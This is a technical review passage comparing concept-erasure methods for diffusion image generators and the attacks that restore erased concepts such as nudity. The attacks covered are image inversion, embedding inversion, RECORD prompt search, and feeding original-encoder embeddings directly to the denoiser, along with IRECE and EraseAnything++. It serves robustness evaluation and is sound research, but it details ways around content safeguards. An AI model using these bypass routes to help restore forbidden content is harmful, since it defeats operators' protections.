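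The attack also works when the attacker has a different version of the unedited model. When the benchmark's developers inverted pictures on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and generated images from the resulting latents with erased versions of 1.4, the object appeared in 89.9% of images for ESD, 78.1% for UCE and 90.5% for Receler. They write that these rates are consistently higher than with matching versions, but UCE's is lower. For ESD and Receler, they suggest that the mismatch produces latents outside the region where training had suppressed the concept.

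### A remedy applied during generation

The same developers propose IRECE (Inference-time Robustness Enhancement for Concept Erasure), which works during image generation and needs no retraining. At one early denoising step, it uses cross-attention maps to find the parts of the latent most closely associated with the concept's name. It replaces them with fresh random noise, so the erased model has to regenerate those parts without the attacker's latent.

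With an inverted picture and an empty prompt, IRECE lowered the rate at which the object returned:

| Inversion run on | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 57.3 → 29.0 | 95.2 → 54.7 | 79.0 → 37.9 |
| Erased model | 92.9 → 35.1 | 94.9 → 54.4 | 94.4 → 42.2 |

These reductions are large, but they still leave the object in at least 29% of images. Automobiles remained in more than 60% of images for every method. The reductions were smaller when the prompt named the concept, except for UCE with inversion on the erased model. For Receler with inversion on the unedited model, the rate fell only from 28.0% to 21.1%. The developers judge image quality from example pictures. In these, the object disappears or turns into something else, while its surroundings stay much the same. They tested IRECE only on inverted pictures, so its effect on learned embeddings is unknown.

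Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can skip IRECE's extra step, just as they can remove Receler's detachable eraser. IRECE is therefore mainly useful to services that control how their images are generated.

### Attacks designed for one defence

None of these studies designed an attack around the weak point of a particular defence. UnlearnDiffAtk and embedding inversion use the gradients of the model they attack, so they adapt to its weights, but they keep the same kind of input and the same objective for every defence. Work on image classifiers suggests that tailoring the attack to the defence matters. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* showed that defences which had withstood standard attacks could fail once researchers adapted the attack to how each one worked.

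The closest equivalent in concept erasure is the embedding that exactly recovers a concept erased by RECE. The form of the edit guarantees that this embedding exists, yet embedding inversion recovered nudity from RECE on fewer than half of the prompts. A standard attack can therefore make a defence look considerably stronger than it is. No similar guarantee is available for RACE, AdvUnlearn and STEREO, so their published attack success rates are best read as lower limits on what a determined attacker could achieve.

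### What a hosted service exposes

Defenders of these methods can answer that most of the damaging results assume access a hosted service doesn't give. Embedding inversion requires the attacker to add a token embedding, and its strongest form needs the erased model's gradients. *M-ErasureBench* itself describes such access as "rarely realistic". UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D also need gradients, even though their output is ordinary text.

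Ring-A-Bell is a fairer test of a service that accepts only prompts, because it doesn't use the erased model. In nudity tests by Srivatsan and colleagues, it succeeded on 0% of prompts against AdvUnlearn, 2.10% against STEREO, 9.47% against RECE and 11.57% against RACE, compared with 35.79% against ESD, which has no adversarial training. On this evidence, adversarial training helps when users can only enter prompts, though MACE limited the attack to 5.26% without it.

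The reply is weaker for services that accept more than text, such as learned embeddings for personalising a model or pictures to edit. If a service accepts embeddings, an attacker can learn one on a public model and submit it, as in the benchmark's "unedited model" rows.

Image editing is harder to defend. If a service inverts uploaded pictures on its own erased model, it recreates the conditions in the benchmark's "erased model" rows, even if the user never sees the weights. The service then provides the access that makes the attack sound unrealistic. The user must already have a picture of the concept, which limits what the service adds, but the operator may have wanted to prevent edited versions of forbidden pictures.

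## Whether a hardened text encoder protects a denoiser that accepts any embedding

AdvUnlearn, S-GRACE, HiRM and TEA change only the text encoder, so the denoiser keeps its original weights and can still generate the erased concept. Let $T_{\theta^*}$ be the original encoder, $T_\theta$ the hardened one and $p$ the concept's name. The hardened encoder turns $p$ into an embedding $T_\theta(p)$ that no longer leads to the concept. But if someone gives the denoiser the original embedding $T_{\theta^*}(p)$, it predicts the same noise as the unedited model. Guidance also uses the embedding of the empty prompt, so if that comes from the original encoder too and the starting noise is the same, the denoiser produces the same picture as the unedited model.

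This attack requires only a copy of the original encoder or an embedding saved from it, with no gradients, example pictures or search. For Stable Diffusion 1.x, the original encoder is OpenAI's public CLIP model. A developer who had trained a new encoder and kept the original private would be better protected, because an attacker would have to search for a suitable embedding. In their section on AdvUnlearn's limitations, Zhang and colleagues discuss computing time but not this weakness.

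### Text, token embeddings and conditioning embeddings

How much the objection matters depends on where a user can intervene. A typed prompt has to pass through the hardened encoder, so training the encoder can help. The low success rates of UnlearnDiffAtk and Ring-A-Bell against AdvUnlearn support this, but a stronger text attack succeeded far more often. *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Beerens, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduced this attack, RECORD, which uses the erased model's gradients to search for prompts of up to 64 ordinary tokens. Against AdvUnlearn with churches erased, RECORD succeeded on 57.0% of images, compared with 1.4% for UnlearnDiffAtk and 7.0% for P4D. For Van Gogh's style, the rates were 33.0% for RECORD and 2.8% for each of the other two.

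A longer prompt gives the attacker more tokens to choose. Shortening the prompt from 64 tokens to 16 lowered RECORD's success rate to 13.6% for Van Gogh but raised it from 50.0% to 63.8% for garbage trucks. AdvUnlearn trains against a single learned vector placed before the concept's name, so it may be less robust to prompts in which a search chooses every token.

Token embeddings, including the new one that embedding inversion learns, still pass through the hardened encoder. The attack's success rate against AdvUnlearn therefore measures how well the hardened encoder handles an unfamiliar token, not what the denoiser could generate if the attacker bypassed the encoder.

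The attack also searches only a small part of the space of embeddings the denoiser accepts. One token embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.x has 768 numbers, while a full conditioning embedding has 77 vectors of that length, or 59,136 numbers. STEREO edits the denoiser, but its low attack success rates under embedding inversion have the same limitation, because they cover only embeddings that the original encoder produces from prompts with a learned token.

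An attacker who can set the conditioning embedding avoids the encoder altogether, so an encoder-only edit should offer no protection.

### Does changing the denoiser close the gap?

Beerens and colleagues tested this on AdvUnlearn and on several methods that edit the denoiser. For each concept, they generated 100 pictures with the original model and then searched for conditioning embeddings that made the erased model reproduce the concept. They tried two objectives, one matching the noise in the pictures and the other matching the original model's predictions. Each objective produced 500 embeddings per model, with one image per embedding. The table shows the higher of the two success rates, in percent, next to RECORD's.

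| Erased concept | ESD, text | AdvUnlearn, text | ESD, direct embedding | ScissorHands, direct embedding | AdvUnlearn, direct embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 64.0 | 33.0 | 99.8 | not tested | 92.8 |
| Church | 75.2 | 57.0 | 100.0 | 64.6 | 100.0 |
| Garbage truck | 38.8 | 50.0 | 98.8 | 18.0 | 96.2 |
| Parachute | 44.6 | 35.6 | 99.4 | 4.8 | 46.6 |
| Nudity | 70.6 | 39.2 | 98.4 | 87.6 | 98.6 |

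Editing the denoiser with ESD gave almost no protection against embeddings fed to it directly. ScissorHands resisted them better when the erased concept was an object, but it also ruins ordinary pictures. The nudity figures are less reliable than the others because the classifier chose among only five labels, one of them empty, and it already found nudity in 38.4% of the pictures AdvUnlearn made from plain prompts.

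The hardened encoder played no part in AdvUnlearn's lower rates for Van Gogh (92.8%) and parachutes (46.6%), so they aren't evidence that it protects the model. AdvUnlearn leaves the denoiser unedited, so the original embedding of Van Gogh's name would restore the original model's rate of 99.4%. The search therefore missed embeddings that would have worked. The lower rate for parachutes must likewise come from the search or the classifier.

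ESD's results are ambiguous for a different reason. The search used pictures of the concept, so some of what the denoiser drew may have come from those pictures. For an operator, though, the practical difference between the two kinds of edit is the effort needed to bypass them. Bypassing AdvUnlearn takes no search, while the search against ESD made 50 passes over 100 pictures in batches of 16, or a little over 300 updates.

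Whether an adversarially trained denoiser would do better is unknown. The comparison left out Receler, RACE, STEREO and RECE, and there seem to be no published success rates for them under unrestricted access to the conditioning embedding. Their designs give some reason for doubt:

- RECE's edit always leaves an exact recovering embedding.
- RACE trains on conditioning embeddings, but only those within 0.1 of the concept's name in every number.
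- STEREO trains on learned tokens that pass through the original encoder.

Beerens and colleagues found embeddings that recover the erased concept near every starting prompt they sampled, including random strings far from the concept's name. They ran this search on ESD and report that the other models they tested behaved the same way. Training on a small region around the name would leave most of these embeddings untouched.

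Hardening both the text encoder and the denoiser can help with typed prompts, as Lee and colleagues found when they combined edits on FLUX. But an attacker who can pass embeddings directly to the denoiser bypasses the encoder, so hardening the encoder does no harm but can't make up for a weak denoiser.

### What different services expose

The objection that the denoiser accepts any embedding is weaker for a hosted service that accepts only text, because the operator runs the encoder and users cannot send the denoiser an embedding. *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024) describes erasure as greatly reducing the match between text and image for chosen concepts. That goal requires only suppressing the concepts, which may be enough for such a service.

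Typed prompts can also defeat methods that edit the denoiser and leave the encoder alone. *Erased but Exploitable* (2026) shows examples in which paraphrased prompts brought nudity back after erasure with UCE and Receler. RECORD threatens either kind of edit, but it needs gradients, which a hosted service doesn't provide. If the service uses published files, such as the encoders Zhang and colleagues share, an attacker can instead prepare prompts on an identical copy.

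The operator must also ensure that every request goes through the hardened encoder. According to *Model Integrity when Unlearning with T2I Diffusion Models* (2024), a practical reason to leave the encoder frozen is that it may be a large language model, with embeddings the developers have already computed for the training data. If a service reused stored embeddings from the original encoder, the erasure would fail even without an attack.

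When a user supplies a learned token, it passes through the hardened text encoder, which blocks some attempts to recover the erased concept. A ready-made conditioning embedding bypasses the encoder, so an operator who has hardened only the encoder should refuse such embeddings or also edit the denoiser.

Reference pictures can bypass the encoder too. If a service inverts an uploaded picture and the user leaves the prompt empty, the hardened encoder supplies only the embedding of an empty prompt. The unedited denoiser should then reproduce the picture about as well as before. *M-ErasureBench* didn't include AdvUnlearn in its tests of inverted pictures, so this is a prediction. A service that turns reference pictures into conditioning vectors with a separate image encoder would have the same weakness.

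If a model's weights are openly released, anyone can replace its hardened encoder with the original. Part of the case for editing the encoder is that one hardened encoder can serve many models, since few encoders exist and community models often leave theirs unchanged. For the same reason, the original encoder is easy to find and compatible with those models. An encoder-only edit can still prevent a released model from producing the erased concept by accident, but it can't stop a user who wants the concept back.

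### Generators with several encoders and no separate cross-attention

Newer generators use several text encoders. If only one is hardened, the others still pass on the original prompt, as in Lee and colleagues' tests on FLUX. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *EraseAnything++* that Stable Diffusion 3 combines two CLIP encoders with T5, which FLUX also uses.

T5 is also harder to work with than CLIP. Its output in FLUX is about 18 times as large as CLIP's in Stable Diffusion 1.x, so searches for adversarial prompts require more computation. Fan and colleagues also searched T5's features for the words closest to "nude" and got "lean", "deer" and "girl". With T5, embedding distance may therefore be a poor way to choose synonyms or unrelated words for training.

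The denoiser in these models is a transformer rather than a U-Net. FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers and instead joins the text and image vectors so that they attend to one another. RECE's formula and Receler's eraser depend on cross-attention, so they need to be adapted. Fan and colleagues adapted UCE, the method RECE builds on. Their version left fewer exposed body parts on I2P than any other method they tested, 173 compared with 605 for the original model. However, FID rose from 21.32 to 30.71.

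There is little evidence on adversarially trained methods for these generators. RECE reduced nudity on Stable Diffusion XL, but was tested only with ordinary prompts. Fan and colleagues also applied AdvUnlearn to FLUX, where it reduced the count of body parts to 203 with an FID of 22.37, but they report no attacks on that model. TEA, which has no inner attack, lowered attack success rates on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and, less strongly, on FLUX. There seem to be no published attack results for Receler, RACE, STEREO or AdvUnlearn on any of the three generators, though newer work may have reported some.

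### EraseAnything++ on FLUX

EraseAnything++ edits the denoiser and leaves the encoders unchanged. It trains a small add-on to the layers that compute queries and keys from the text. The loss combines ESD's erasing loss, rewritten for a model that predicts velocity, with a penalty on attention to the concept's tokens. Training shuffles the words of the prompt so that the model can't just learn to ignore one position.

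The method has no inner attack. It treats erasure as a constrained problem, in which each step should erase as much as possible while limiting damage to other concepts. Let $g_e$ and $g_p$ be the gradients of the erasing and preservation losses. The model moves against the direction

$$d=g_e+\lambda g_p,\qquad \lambda=\max\left(0,\ \frac{-g_e\cdot g_p-\varepsilon}{\lVert g_p\rVert^2}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted rate of increase in the preservation loss. Suppose $g_e=(3,4)$, $g_p=(-1,0)$ and $\varepsilon=1$. A plain erasing step would increase the preservation loss at a rate of 3. The formula gives $\lambda=2$ and a corrected direction of $(1,4)$, which brings the rate down to 1. In practice, Fan and colleagues avoid computing both gradients by adjusting $\lambda$ according to how the preservation loss has just changed.

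The preservation loss includes a term meant to make the concept's attention features resemble those of unrelated words and differ from those of a synonym. Lowering the term as printed would do the opposite, so the formula may contain a sign error. The synonyms seem to matter, because without them the number of exposed body parts on I2P was 251 instead of 182. The full method had an FID of 21.67, close to the original model's.

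Fan and colleagues measured robustness with UnlearnDiffAtk, Ring-A-Bell and ReFlux, an attack on FLUX. The table gives success rates in percent. EAP is Bui and colleagues' adversarial preservation method.

| Method | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | ReFlux |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 76.14 | 11.01 | 86.24 |
| ESD-u | 70.64 | 18.34 | 89.91 |
| MACE | 79.81 | 32.11 | 85.32 |
| EAP | 98.16 | 35.77 | 99.08 |
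| EraseAnything++ | 68.80 | 22.93 | 86.24 |

The EraseAnything++ paper reports that its method had the lowest attack success rate on every benchmark, but its figures contradict this. Both versions of ESD did better against Ring-A-Bell, and MACE did slightly better against ReFlux. The percentages are consistent with 109 prompts, so the lead over ESD-u under UnlearnDiffAtk is only two prompts. EraseAnything++ preserves ordinary pictures better than ESD, but these results don't show that it is more robust.

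Fan and colleagues describe all three attacks as prompt attacks, but ReFlux may require more than prompt access. It appears to come from a 2025 paper on FLUX called *Erased but Not Forgotten*, a different work from the backdoor study of the same title. That paper's attack fine-tunes the model, so results against it would show what someone with the weights can do rather than what a user can do with prompts alone. None of the three attacks tests unrestricted access to the conditioning embedding.

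EraseAnything++ also works on Open-Sora, a video generator that uses T5. With Ring-A-Bell's prompts, a detector found nudity in 8.04% of frames, compared with 28.63% for the original model and 6.97% for T2VUnlearning, a rival method that preserved movement less well. In video, erasure can also fail when a concept missing from the opening frames appears later. On a set of detailed nudity prompts, this happened in 7.18% of the videos that started without nudity.
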